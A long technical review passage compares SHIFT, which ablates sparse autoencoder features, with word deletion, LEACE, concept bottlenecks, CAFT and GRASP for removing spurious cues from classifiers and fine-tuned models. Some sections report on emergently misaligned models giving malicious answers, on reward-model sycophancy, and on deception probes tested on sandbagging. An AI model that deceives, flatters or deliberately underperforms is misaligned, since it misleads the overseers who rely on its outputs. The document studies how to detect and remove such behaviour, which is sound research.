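The reply mentions that SHIFT keeps one advantage over deletion, since nobody needs to have noticed the cue beforehand. Marks called this a minor point and later commented that he was unsure whether interpretability is useful for discovering spurious correlations at all. On this dataset, discovery would have been easy without SAEs. A word-counting classifier scores every word, so anyone who trained one on the ambiguous set and sorted the scores would very likely find "she" and "he" near the top. Marks says that baselines, including ordinary linear probes that identify spurious correlations, lowered his expectations for SAEs.

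He wrote in the later comment that he was more impressed that SHIFT can remove a known cue without labelled data that isolate gender. But word deletion can do this too, since it needs a list of words and no gender labels. The critique therefore applies most directly to the use of SHIFT that its first author values most. He acknowledged that the critique made him less confident that SHIFT would work on harder cues. He maintained the conceptual argument that interpretability could in principle handle a type of problem that hardly any other technique can address.

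That argument assumes that suitable labels are unavailable. A critic could reply that training SAEs and interpreting their features also takes a lot of effort, and that spending it on collecting or writing examples instead would often produce the labels. This would obviously work for the nurse and professor example, but it might not for a cue like "the overseer approves".

### Ablating features after the words have been read

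Karvonen and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that SHIFT can work without embedding features. They compared the effects of ablating gender features at different places in Pythia. The post partly replicates this comparison. "Standard" in the table refers to the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained. There is one SAE for each of the three sites in every layer, plus one for the embeddings.

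| Where the features are ablated | Number of SAEs | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | 59% |
| Embeddings and layers 0–4, standard | 16 | 88% |
| Embeddings only, standard | 1 | 86% |
| Layers 0–4, standard | 15 | 84% |
| Layers 3–4, standard | 6 | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, residual stream only, standard | 2 | 79% |
| Layer 4, residual stream only, TopK | 1 | 90% |

With the standard SAEs, accuracy declines slowly as the ablations move to later layers. Ablating their features only in the last two layers before the probe still raises accuracy by 20 points. The single TopK SAE gives the highest accuracy, although it acts only at layer 4, after earlier layers have processed every "she" and "he" and could have used them.

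Ablating features at layer 4 achieved 90%, more than any of the other runs. It would have achieved little if SHIFT could work only by editing the input, so the result is evidence against that version of the critique. But the critique is about features for individual words, which can exist at any layer. The residual stream is a running total, so the vector for "she" at layer 4 still contains much of the embedding of "she". An SAE at layer 4 could easily have a feature that is active only on that word. Ablating it would subtract the female component from each "she" just before the average is taken, with much the same effect on the probe as removing the word.

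An abstract gender feature, by contrast, would be active on words like "hospital" and "graduated" when the person described is a woman, and inactive on the same words when the person is a man. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two kinds of feature, because ablating either makes the probe fairer, but their activations can. If nearly all the activity of the ablated features falls on pronouns, titles and names, the TopK SAE features only encode which words were in the input. Karvonen and colleagues don't report this breakdown.

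Comparing the two experiments gives a slight hint that the SAE does more than the word list. At layer 4, deleting the words and training a new probe gave 86.5% accuracy, while the TopK SAE gave 90%. The SAE may have removed gender information carried by first names and family words, which were not deleted, but a longer word list might have done the same. The two experiments also used separately trained probes, with accuracies of about 62% and 59% before any correction. And 90% may be a favourable case, since Karvonen and colleagues trained many SAEs and elsewhere report the best accuracy from any of them. A more informative test would be to delete the gendered words first and then apply SHIFT at layer 4 to the scrubbed text. Any improvement from 86.5% towards 93% would have to come from removing gender information outside the deleted words.

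Better SAEs raise the same difficulty. Muhamed and colleagues used SAEs specialised on text similar to the biographies, and ablation without retraining gave 90.2% profession accuracy and 88.5% in the worst group. They compare this with 88.5% and 76.0% for general SAEs. Those figures are identical to the ones Marks and colleagues got with human judgements, whereas Muhamed and colleagues chose how many features to ablate by profession accuracy on a development set. Some of the 12.5-point gain in the worst group may therefore come from the choice of features rather than the SAEs. In any case, an SAE with more complete features for "she", "née" and "Mrs" would improve these figures just as much as one with an abstract feature for gender.

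Gemma is a somewhat better case for SHIFT, because SHIFT with retraining worked there without an embedding SAE. But the lowest SAEs that Marks and colleagues used are in layer 0, where each word's identity is still easy to read, so this result doesn't rule out word features either.

The sparse regression that Yin and colleagues used to list influential features can also serve as the classifier. To remove gender, a person identifies the gender features and sets them to zero. Yin and colleagues also tried training a new classifier after this step. They matched SHIFT's profession accuracy on the biographies and report gender accuracies near 50% with three language models. They also report worst-group accuracies at least as good as those of the best method that had no access to balanced data.

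### Concept bottleneck probing

Word deletion needs a list of words for the cue. A user who doesn't know the cue can instead list words for the intended signal and prevent the probe from using anything else. Marks and colleagues included a baseline of this kind, **concept bottleneck probing**, which they adapted from a method for models that handle both text and images. Marks says concept bottlenecks are the only other technique he knows of that works under SHIFT's assumptions.

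They chose 20 keywords, half of them about nursing (such as "nurse", "triage" and "medication") and half about academic work (such as "professor", "tenure" and "dissertation"). For each keyword, they took the model's activation vector *r<sub>i</sub>* on the keyword's last token and subtracted the average over all 20:

$$c_i = r_i - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} r_k$$

Without this subtraction, the keyword vectors all pointed in nearly the same direction. They then compared the averaged activation vector *x* of each biography with every keyword, using the cosine of the angle between them:

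$$z_i = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert}$$

The probe receives only the 20 numbers *z<sub>i</sub>*, and logistic regression fits its weights on the ambiguous set as usual. The original Pythia probe could use any direction in a 512-dimensional space. The keyword vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 19 dimensions, and the new probe cannot use gender information outside that span.

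The last two columns of the table follow from profession and gender accuracy by the same arithmetic as before.

| Model | Profession | Gender | Worst group | Groups seen in training | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| Gemma | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 90.1% |

On Gemma, the bottleneck removes almost all dependence on gender, leaving a gap of 0.2 points between the seen and unseen groups. SHIFT with retraining leaves a gap of 4.8 points but has higher profession accuracy, at 95.0%, because the bottleneck also discards information about profession that the 20 keywords don't capture. Without retraining, SHIFT does far worse than the bottleneck, with 76.0% profession accuracy and 50.0% in the worst group.

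On Pythia, some gender information still reaches the probe, and SHIFT performs better with or without retraining. This may be because the keywords themselves carry gender information. Suppose the vector for "nurse" has a profession component of 1 and a gender component of 0.5, because the model associates nurses with women. If a male nurse's biography has a profession component of 1 and a gender component of −1, its dot product with "nurse" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which still indicates a nurse. If its gender component is −3, the dot product is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the biography looks more like a professor's. If "nurse" and "healthcare" differ mainly in how strongly the model associates them with women, the probe can also recover gender by subtracting one similarity from the other.

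With twenty words and a few lines of code, this method achieves much of what SHIFT does, without anyone having to know the cue. Marks and colleagues tried different ways of normalising the vectors and averaging over tokens, but they describe only one list of keywords and don't report whether 100 keywords, or phrases instead of single words, would have closed the remaining gap. More keywords could preserve more information about profession but would also make it easier for information about gender to remain.

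Unlike SHIFT, the bottleneck requires the user to write down what the intended signal looks like. That is easy for nursing but hard for "good behaviour", where a SHIFT user would only have to recognise irrelevant features when they appear.

### When labels for the cue are available

With disambiguating labels, there are several established methods, and most are simpler than SHIFT.

**LEACE** removes a labelled concept from activation vectors. Karvonen and colleagues list it among the linear methods for concept erasure. Earlier methods in that field found the concept's direction with principal components or by training a series of linear classifiers. For a cue with two values, LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations, in the least-squares sense, that gives both values the same average activation vector. After this change, no linear classifier can predict the cue on the fitting data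 with a lower loss than a classifier that ignores the activations. LEACE has a closed-form solution, so it needs no training loop.

The neuron example from the previous section shows why LEACE needs balanced data with gender labels. Neuron A had the value 3*g* + 2*p* and neuron B the value 2*g* + *p*, with *g* for gender and *p* for profession, each +1 or −1. With balanced, labeled data, LEACE finds that 2B − A equals *g*. It then subtracts *g* times (3, 2) from (A, B), which leaves (2*p*, *p*), a pair that depends only on profession. On the ambiguous set, *g* and *p* are always equal, so every biography has activations of either (5, 3) or (−5, −3). The only way to give women and men the same average is to move every biography to (0, 0), which erases profession along with gender.

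LEACE needs text in which gender varies separately from profession, but it doesn't need profession labels for that text. Such data are easy to get for gender, because biographies of people in other occupations can be labeled by their pronouns. One could fit LEACE to those biographies and then train the nurse and professor probe on the ambiguous set. Marks and colleagues did not include this baseline, since their problem statement rules out labels that isolate the cue. It would still be a useful comparison, because a user who knows that gender is the problem has little reason to avoid such labels.

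**Reweighting** gives examples from rare groups more influence during training, usually in inverse proportion to group size. If a training set had 950 female nurses and 50 male ones, each male nurse would count 19 times as much as each female nurse. The method requires labels for both profession and gender, or some way to infer the groups, and at least a few examples from each group. It fails on the ambiguous set for the same reason as the method of Sagawa and colleagues.

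**Last-layer retraining** refits only the final linear layer of a biased network, using a smaller dataset in which the cue doesn't predict the label. The assumption is that the network has learned the intended signal but gives it too little weight. A probe is just a final linear layer, so last-layer retraining for the biographies would mean refitting the probe on balanced data. The oracle does this, and SHIFT with retraining nearly matches it.

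SHIFT can therefore replace a full balanced training set on this task, but that doesn't show how many labels it saves. One could estimate this by training the oracle on 10, 50 and 200 balanced biographies to find when it starts to outperform SHIFT. If 50 were enough, most users would do better to label that many than to use SHIFT.

The table lists what a user of each method must know or have in advance, besides the ambiguous set and the language model.

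| Method | Must the user know the cue? | Extra labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | No, but the judge must recognise it as irrelevant when it appears | None | SAEs for the model, general text, and someone to judge the features |
| Word deletion | Yes, including the words that express it | None | A cue that depends on particular words |
| Concept bottleneck probing | No | None | Keywords that describe the intended signal |
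| LEACE | Yes | Cue labels on text where the cue varies separately from the intended signal | None |
| Reweighting | Usually | Task and cue labels on the training data | Some examples in every group |
| Last-layer retraining | Usually, in order to balance the data | Task labels on a set where the cue doesn't predict the answer | A network that already represents the intended signal |

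## Tests on other tasks

Deleting "she" and "he" works on the biographies because a few words provide most of the gender cue. Nobody could list the words that signal a malicious persona or a habit of flattering the user, so a method that handles such cues would be worth more effort. Researchers have tried procedures related to SHIFT on several cues of this kind, but most of these procedures changed at least one essential part, such as the SAE or the person who judges its features.

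### A persona learned from insecure code

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model further on a narrow task, can teach the model an unwanted pattern along with the wanted one. When researchers fine-tuned a coding model to write programs with hidden security holes, it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment. A plausible explanation is that the model learns both insecure code and the persona of someone who would write it on purpose, because the two appear together in every training example, as gender and profession do in the ambiguous set.

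Casademunt and colleagues' concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), from 2025, removes unwanted directions while the model is learning. The candidate directions are SAE features or principal components, and both come from methods that use no labels. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, describe the selection as automated interpretation in natural language, which takes the place of SHIFT's human judge. During fine-tuning, CAFT ablates the chosen directions from the residual stream. For a direction *u* of length one, ablation in its simplest form replaces the activation vector *h* with

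$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$$

The model then cannot lower the training loss by responding more strongly along *u*, so it has to learn the task in some other way. SHIFT's optional retraining step uses the same idea but refits only a probe, while CAFT trains the language model itself.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists CAFT's results on a coding model with 32 billion parameters. "Misaligned answers" is the percentage of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned. "Vulnerable code" measures how well the model learned its assigned task, on which it scored 39.9% before fine-tuning.

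| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

Ablating principal components removed seven-eighths of the misalignment and ablating SAE features removed two-fifths, although the SAE version learned slightly more of the task. SAEs did poorly here on a cue that no word list could remove. This may be because the persona lies close to a single direction, as earlier research on emergent misalignment found. A principal component could capture all of such a direction, while an SAE might divide it among many features or leave part of it in the error term. The figures have no error bars, and the CAFT rows were probably copied from the original publication, so small differences between the rows mean little.

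### Reading the cue from the weight change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues propose GRASP, a method that finds the unwanted direction without an SAE or any labels. They first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction Δ*W* to each of many weight matrices. They then use singular value decomposition to split each Δ*W* into a sum of simple pieces, ordered by size. Each piece reads one direction *v* from the input and writes one direction *u* to the output. They assume that the largest piece, with directions *u*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>1</sub>, represents the spurious cue.

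Three assumptions support this step:

1. The cue is coherent. Every training example pushes the weights along the same pair of directions, *u<sub>S</sub>* and *v<sub>S</sub>*, with an average strength of *ᾱ<sub>S</sub>*.
2. The task is complex. Its average push on the weights, *μ<sub>T</sub>*, spreads about evenly over *r<sub>T</sub>* directions, because writing insecure code involves many separate skills.
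3. The cue is surprising. The pretrained model did not expect it to accompany the task, so learning it takes a much larger push than learning the task does.

Under these assumptions, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{r_T}} - \varepsilon_N$$

The left side is 1 when both pairs of directions match perfectly and 0 when either pair is perpendicular. The ratio *ρ* is the size of the task's average push *μ<sub>T</sub>* divided by the cue's average strength *ᾱ<sub>S</sub>*. The error *ε<sub>N</sub>* comes from variation between training examples and shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of examples. More data reduces only this error term.

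When *N* is large enough to ignore that term, the theorem guarantees a match of at least 0.96 if the cue's push is ten times the task's and the task spreads over 25 directions. The guarantee falls to 0.60 if the two pushes are equally large, and to 0 if the task also spreads over only four directions. A guarantee of 0 is uninformative because the left side can never be negative.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the theorem applies only when the cue dominates. But every nonzero matrix has a largest piece, and GRASP removes it whether or not it is the cue. A user can't calculate the bound either, because that requires separating the cue's effect from the task's. The researchers suggest checking that the first singular value is much larger than the second, which shows that one direction dominates but not that it is spurious. They also suggest inspecting the top directions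 and deciding whether to remove them, which again requires human judgment, this time without a dictionary of features to read.

The biography probe would not meet these conditions. It has a single row of weights, so its only singular direction is the probe itself, and removing that would remove profession along with gender. In a larger classifier, the third assumption would be doubtful, because a pretrained language model has probably already learned many social stereotypes, such as the association between nurses and women.

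Once GRASP has the directions, it discards the first fine-tune and starts again. At each step, it subtracts from the gradient *g* the part that would strengthen the suspected cue:

$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g,\, u_1 v_1^\top \rangle\, u_1 v_1^\top$$

The model keeps whatever it already represented along these directions, but fine-tuning cannot easily make it rely on them more. On the insecure code task, the resulting model gave no misaligned answers and 92.3% of its code was vulnerable, which is better than either version of CAFT on both measures.

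The other two tasks gave mixed results. In one, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned on bad medical advice. After ordinary training, 2.7% of its answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 0.5% with GRASP. Its adherence to the medical task stayed at 2.28 out of 5. Ablating a direction from the same weight change during fine-tuning left 1.3% of answers misaligned but raised adherence to 2.85, so neither intervention was better on both measures.

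For the third task, the team fine-tuned a model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.397 with GRASP. The substance of the model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 after GRASP and 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning, but it had scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so both procedures made the advice worse.

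### SAE probes on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison for ordinary classification. They trained probes on 113 datasets, mainly with activations from Gemma-2-9B. Their SAE probes used only the features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. Adding these probes to a set of standard methods, and choosing among them by validation performance, gave no overall improvement, even when training data were scarce or the classes were unbalanced. When training labels were wrong, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression.

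They also tested probes on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because the text was in another language. SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. To find out whether spurious features were responsible, they applied something close to SHIFT's second and third steps to three of the tasks on which SAE probes did badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described the top eight features for each task, and OpenAI's o1 ranked them by relevance. They then built probes from only the highest-ranked features. Unlike a SHIFT judge, o1 knew how the test examples would differ from the training examples.

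Keeping one feature instead of eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and by 0.052 on another. The paper reports an increase of 0.077 on the third task, recognising politicians, but concludes that this task needs all eight features, so the AUC presumably fell. The gains were small compared with what the probes lost on the changed examples.

One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The feature that o1 ranked first had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French, because it responded to the English phrase but not to the French one. A SHIFT judge would rightly call this feature relevant, even though it recognises words rather than the concept. Hua suspected that the gender features in the biographies also recognise words rather than the concept of gender.

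Descriptions can also mislead a judge. The best feature for recognising places in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a judge who trusted the description would have deleted the feature.

### Faults in the data

SAE features were more useful for finding faults in datasets. In a task that involved telling human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature achieved an AUC of 0.82 while responding mainly to full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the last character of each text and found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Nobody had planted this spurious cue, so it is a more realistic discovery than the one in the biographies.

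But an ordinary probe also revealed the punctuation cue. The team ran their logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation. This method needs only one probe and some text, but it gives a single ranking in which a strong cue could hide weaker ones. An SAE lists features separately, and public websites already show the passages that activate them. Kantamneni and colleagues count both as advantages of SAEs.

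Another feature seemed to find wrong labels in CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. It often activated on ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A vote among three language models differed from the original label on 25% of 1,000 sentences. Logistic regression also found mislabelled sentences, but where the vote and the label differed, the single feature matched the vote much more often than logistic regression did.

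That advantage is smaller than it sounds. All the classifiers had about the same overall accuracy against the vote, so the feature must have lost on the other sentences what it gained on the disputed quarter. A 15-point gain on the disputed quarter would mean a 5-point loss on the rest. The feature may also have done well partly because it fitted the original labels less closely. A classifier that guessed at random would match the vote on about half of the disputed sentences, while one that reproduced the original labels would match it on none.

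### Toxic chats, preferences and diagnoses

The method most similar to SHIFT on other text tasks comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*. They trained an SAE on activations from Mistral-7B and had a language model rate each feature's relevance to the task as "yes", "probably", "maybe" or "no", based on the ten passages that activated the feature most strongly. They then subtracted from the activations every feature that had a clear meaning but was not rated "yes", and trained the classifier on what remained.

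They added a penalty to the training loss. If *θ* is the classifier's weight vector and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the direction of a rejected feature, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_{c} |\theta \cdot w_c|$$

The penalty discourages the classifier from using other features that point in similar directions to the rejected ones. Suppose the judge rejects a feature for gender but keeps a feature for the name Alice, and their directions have a dot product of 0.6. Subtracting the gender feature leaves the Alice feature in place, but the penalty discourages the classifier from using it.

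The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. The reward column instead shows accuracy at predicting which of two chatbot responses people preferred. Early stopping ends training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. Spectral regularisation is a general penalty on the weights that doesn't involve features.

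| Method | Toxic chats | Reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 41.0 | 69.0 | 63.2 |
| Features removed, no penalty | 40.8 | 67.5 | 64.1 |
| Features removed, with penalty | 50.4 | 72.4 | 68.2 |
| Spectral regularisation | 44.8 | 71.5 | 64.2 |

SHIFT with retraining, which removes features and then trains a new classifier, gave no clear improvement on any of the three tasks. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that retained features still carry the rejected information. On the biographies, retraining after ablation was enough, perhaps because a few features carried most of the gender signal.

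The penalty accounts for the improvement, but it is uncertain how much of that depends on the judge. The SAE has 65,536 features, and Mistral's activation vector has 4,096 coordinates. If the judge rejected most of the features, their directions could cover the whole space, and the penalty would act partly as a general limit on the classifier's weights. On the reward task, spectral regularisation, which doesn't require judging features, achieved more than two-thirds of the gain over early stopping. Testing a penalty on randomly chosen features would isolate the judgements' contribution, but the team's ablation experiments varied only the SAE's training and the penalty. The improvement on diagnosis is also uncertain, because scores varied by about six points between random seeds.

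### Backgrounds in photographs

Work on images usually starts from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and captions in a common space. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) tests the ablation of SAE features on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Worst-group accuracy was 77.78% without ablation. Ablating features at the first six layers, with several SAEs, gave 29 results between 76.11% and 83.33%. These percentages are consistent with test groups of 180 images, which would mean that the best result classified ten more images correctly than the original model did. Almost all the results were at or above the starting accuracy, but the highest of 29 is probably partly due to luck.

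Other image studies remove spurious directions without an SAE. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) split CLIP's output into 50 concepts and removed those for the background in the waterbird photographs, which improved worst-group accuracy by 22.6%. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) took 4,096 singular vectors from the weights of CLIP's last four layers. GPT-5-mini rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each vector's description related to background or location, and the method deleted every vector rated 3 or more. This is very similar to SHIFT's judging step, and it shows that a language model can judge directions that don't come from an SAE. But the prompt named background as the cue, so GPT-5-mini didn't have to identify the cue itself.

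### Length, formatting and flattery in reward models

A reward model scores a chatbot's responses, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Reward models are a good test for SHIFT because the human ratings they are trained on can favour well-presented or flattering responses over correct ones. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) ablated SAE features to make reward models less sensitive to Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. They wrote 500 pairs of responses that differed only in formatting, then ablated the ten features whose activity differed most strongly and consistently between the two versions.

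They tested six reward models on questions with one correct and one incorrect response. In the hard set, only the incorrect response has the attractive formatting, and average accuracy rose from 46.2% to 53.5%. In the easy set, the correct response usually has the better formatting, and accuracy fell from 88.1% to 83.0%. If style no longer mattered, accuracy should be similar in both sets. The gap shrank from 41.9 to 29.5 points, so about 70% of it remained. Some of the remaining gap may come from other aspects of style, such as length.

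Sun and colleagues conclude that SAEs are necessary, because subtracting the average activation difference between formatted and plain responses reduced overall accuracy to nearly chance. This baseline is weak because it subtracts the same vector from every response, including plain ones that have no formatting to remove. On one reward model, accuracy rose to 81.5% on the hard set and fell to 20.8% on the easy set, which suggests that the model had begun to score plain text higher than formatted text. LEACE would be a stronger comparison. Removing the Markdown symbols before scoring would be even simpler, just as deleting words was for the biographies.

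The paired responses were enough to identify the features, so nobody had to interpret them. The formatting features were mostly in layers 1 to 3 and responded to symbols such as the asterisks around bold text. In a second test, adding small politeness markers to the incorrect responses lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and ablation raised it to 66.0%. Formatting and politeness markers are both about as easy to find in the text as "she" and "he".

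Researchers have used methods other than SHIFT to try to remove the influence of length and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of informing them) from reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses an encoder that resembles an SAE, but trains selected dimensions to represent attributes fixed in advance, such as length, sycophancy and confidence. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a new representation meant to be insensitive to spurious attributes. Both use training to isolate the spurious attributes, whereas SHIFT relies on a reader to identify the spurious features. *SAFER* (2025) rates a reward model's SAE features, but for their relevance to safety, and uses them to corrupt or clean the preference data.

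Removing one cue may also increase reliance on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that measures to reduce length bias can shift training pressure towards sycophancy and expressed confidence, because these cues occur together. A SHIFT judge could in principle reject features for all three at once, which would be an advantage over methods that target a single named bias. This would require the SAE to have recognisable features for sycophancy, and those features to appear on the judge's list.

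### Deception probes

A deception probe is meant to detect lying from a model's activations. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on narrow data seem to rely on style, such as hedging and shorter answers. Training on more varied examples helped, so ordinary data collection can solve part of this problem.

Yoo and Skapars instead chose a probe's inputs by having a language model interpret them. They reduced Llama-3.1-8B's activations during role-play scenarios to the top 100 principal components and trained probes on these. For each component, a language model read the eight examples at either end and rated from 1 to 10 how well the contrast would carry over to new settings. They ran this rating twice. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 both times and trained a new probe on those alone.

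The table shows AUC on two kinds of deception that were absent from training. The last column shows results from a comparison run that used labelled examples from the new setting to choose components.

| Test | All activations | Chosen by the judge | Chosen with test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

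The judge's 19 components closed 78% of the gap on the first test and 25% on the second. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on both, so using fewer components was not enough by itself. Components that the original probe weighted heavily also transferred poorly, which supports SHIFT's premise that the directions a classifier relies on most may be the ones to discard. The evidence comes from one language model and one training set, and a third test left too little room for improvement to be informative.

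These are principal components, and nobody seems to have run the same experiment with SAE features. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained deception probes on SAE features from Gemma-2-27B, without having a judge remove any of them, and found no clear improvement over probes trained on ordinary activations. No published study of sycophancy in reward models appears to have had a person or a language model examine the SAE features behind the scores and delete the irrelevant ones either. SHIFT therefore remains untested on the overseer's approval, the cue that Marks and colleagues gave as a reason for developing it.

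## Turning the procedure into a score for sparse autoencoders

In the experiments so far, researchers used an SAE to try to improve a classifier. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used the same procedure to evaluate SAEs instead. They trained a biased probe, repeated the ablation with many SAEs, and graded each SAE by how much the probe improved. They called this score **Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR)** and added a second one, **Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP)**, for datasets that have no spurious cue. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included both scores in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations that they ran on more than 200 SAEs.

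SAE developers wanted such a test because nobody has a correct list of a language model's features to check a dictionary against. Most of them compared SAEs on L0 and reconstruction error, which require no labels but can mislead. For example, a dictionary of unlimited size could give every activation vector its own direction. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active feature per token, without explaining anything.

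Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem, called **feature absorption**. Every pig is a mammal, so a feature for pigs and a feature for mammals would both be active on "pig". An SAE can lower L0 by learning a feature for "mammals except pigs" instead of one for all mammals, but this leaves a gap that the feature's description would not mention. In SHIFT, ablating a feature for female words that is inactive on "actress" would leave part of the cue in place.

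SCR and TPP are meant to measure two properties that these gaps and overlaps damage. Completeness means that a small group of features captures the whole concept, and isolation means that different concepts have different features.

### Choosing features with a formula

SHIFT's attribution scores required gradients through several layers of the language model. Karvonen and colleagues used a single SAE at the layer where the probe reads its input, so they could store the activations once and reuse them for every SAE. For feature *i* and concept *c*, the attribution score is

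$$I(i, c) = (v_i \cdot w_c)\,\big(\bar f_i^{\,+} - \bar f_i^{\,-}\big)$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the feature's direction and *w<sub>c</sub>* is the weight vector of a probe for the concept. The last two terms are the feature's average strength on texts with the concept and on texts without it. The dot product measures how far one unit of the feature moves the probe's logit. Multiplying by the difference in average strength gives a score of zero to features that are, on average, equally active on both kinds of text.

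These scores have a simple meaning. If one writes each activation vector as features, bias and error, and averages the logit over each class, the bias cancels and leaves

$$\bar z^{+} - \bar z^{-} = \sum_i I(i,c) + w_c \cdot \big(\bar\epsilon^{\,+} - \bar\epsilon^{\,-}\big)$$

The left side is the gap between the two classes' average logits. Each feature's score is its share of that gap. Ablating a group of features reduces the gap by exactly the sum of their scores, which isn't true of SHIFT's loss-based scores. The scores don't determine accuracy, because accuracy depends on where individual texts fall relative to the cut-off.

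The next step is to rank the features and ablate the top *N*. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. The first, which imitates SHIFT, ranks features by the size of their scores for the biased probe, then has a language model remove any that are related to the intended task. The second ranks features without a language model, using their scores for a separate probe trained to recognise the spurious cue.

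To see what the second probe contributes, suppose the nursing feature has an average strength of 0.6 in nurses' biographies and 0 in professors', regardless of gender. Suppose also that the female-words feature averages 0.5 in women's biographies and 0.1 in men's.

| Feature | Score for the biased probe, ambiguous set | Score for a gender probe, balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Female words | 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 | 3 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2 |
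| Nursing | 2 × (0.6 − 0) = 1.2 | 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.3) = 0 |
| Full stops | 0.4 × (2 − 2) = 0 | 0.4 × (2 − 2) = 0 |

The nursing feature ranks first with the biased probe, so someone has to read the list and keep it from being ablated. With the gender probe, the nursing feature scores zero because half of the women in the balanced set are professors and half of the men are nurses.

The gender probe is useful only if its training data include male nurses and female professors. In the ambiguous set, the gender labels and the profession labels are identical, so a gender probe trained there would be the same as the biased probe. The second method therefore relies on disambiguating labels, which SHIFT was designed not to need. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged this by equating the method with the feature skyline of Marks and colleagues, which could also use the balanced set.

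*SAEBench* uses only the second method. SCR and SHIFT therefore differ in several respects:

| | SHIFT | SCR in *SAEBench* |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The classifier, before and after repair | The SAE |
| How to choose features | A person reads them | A formula ranks them |
| Cue labels needed | None | Labels on texts where cue and intended signal come apart |
| Where to ablate | Many sites up to the probe | The probe's own layer |
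| Retraining | Optional | None |

Using labels to score an SAE is reasonable, just as an examiner may use an answer key. But a high score shows only that the SAE has suitable features and that someone with gender labels can find them, not that someone without the labels would have found them.

### Spurious Correlation Removal

The score compares three accuracies on the balanced set:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

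*A*<sub>base</sub> is the biased probe's accuracy on the intended task, *A*<sub>abl</sub> is its accuracy after the ablation, and *A*<sub>oracle</sub> is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. A score of 0 means the ablation left accuracy unchanged, and a score of 1 means the ablated probe is as accurate as the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation lowers accuracy.

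For nurses and professors on Pythia-70M, the biased probe had a profession accuracy of 0.72, and the best SAE raised it to 0.91. The 2024 paper doesn't list the oracle's accuracy, but if it was 0.95, the score is

$$\frac{0.91 - 0.72}{0.95 - 0.72} = \frac{0.19}{0.23} \approx 0.83$$

The best SAE thus recovered about five-sixths of the lost accuracy. If the oracle's accuracy were 0.93, as Marks and colleagues measured for their own Pythia probe, the same result would score 0.90.

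Dividing by the available improvement makes different tasks more comparable, because a 19-point gain is more impressive when 23 points were available than when 31 were. It also makes the score sensitive to the oracle's accuracy when the biased probe is already good. If the probe starts at 0.90 accuracy and an ablation raises it to 0.92, the score would be 0.40 with an oracle at 0.95 and 0.67 with an oracle at 0.93.

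An SCR score can be low because the SAE failed to isolate the cue or because the ablation moved the probe's cut-off, and the formula doesn't distinguish between these causes. Applying the formula to the human-judged ablations of Marks and colleagues gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma. Retraining the probe would raise both scores to 1.00. The Gemma SAEs were good enough to remove gender without losing the profession signal, but they would have scored poorly because SCR leaves out the retraining step.

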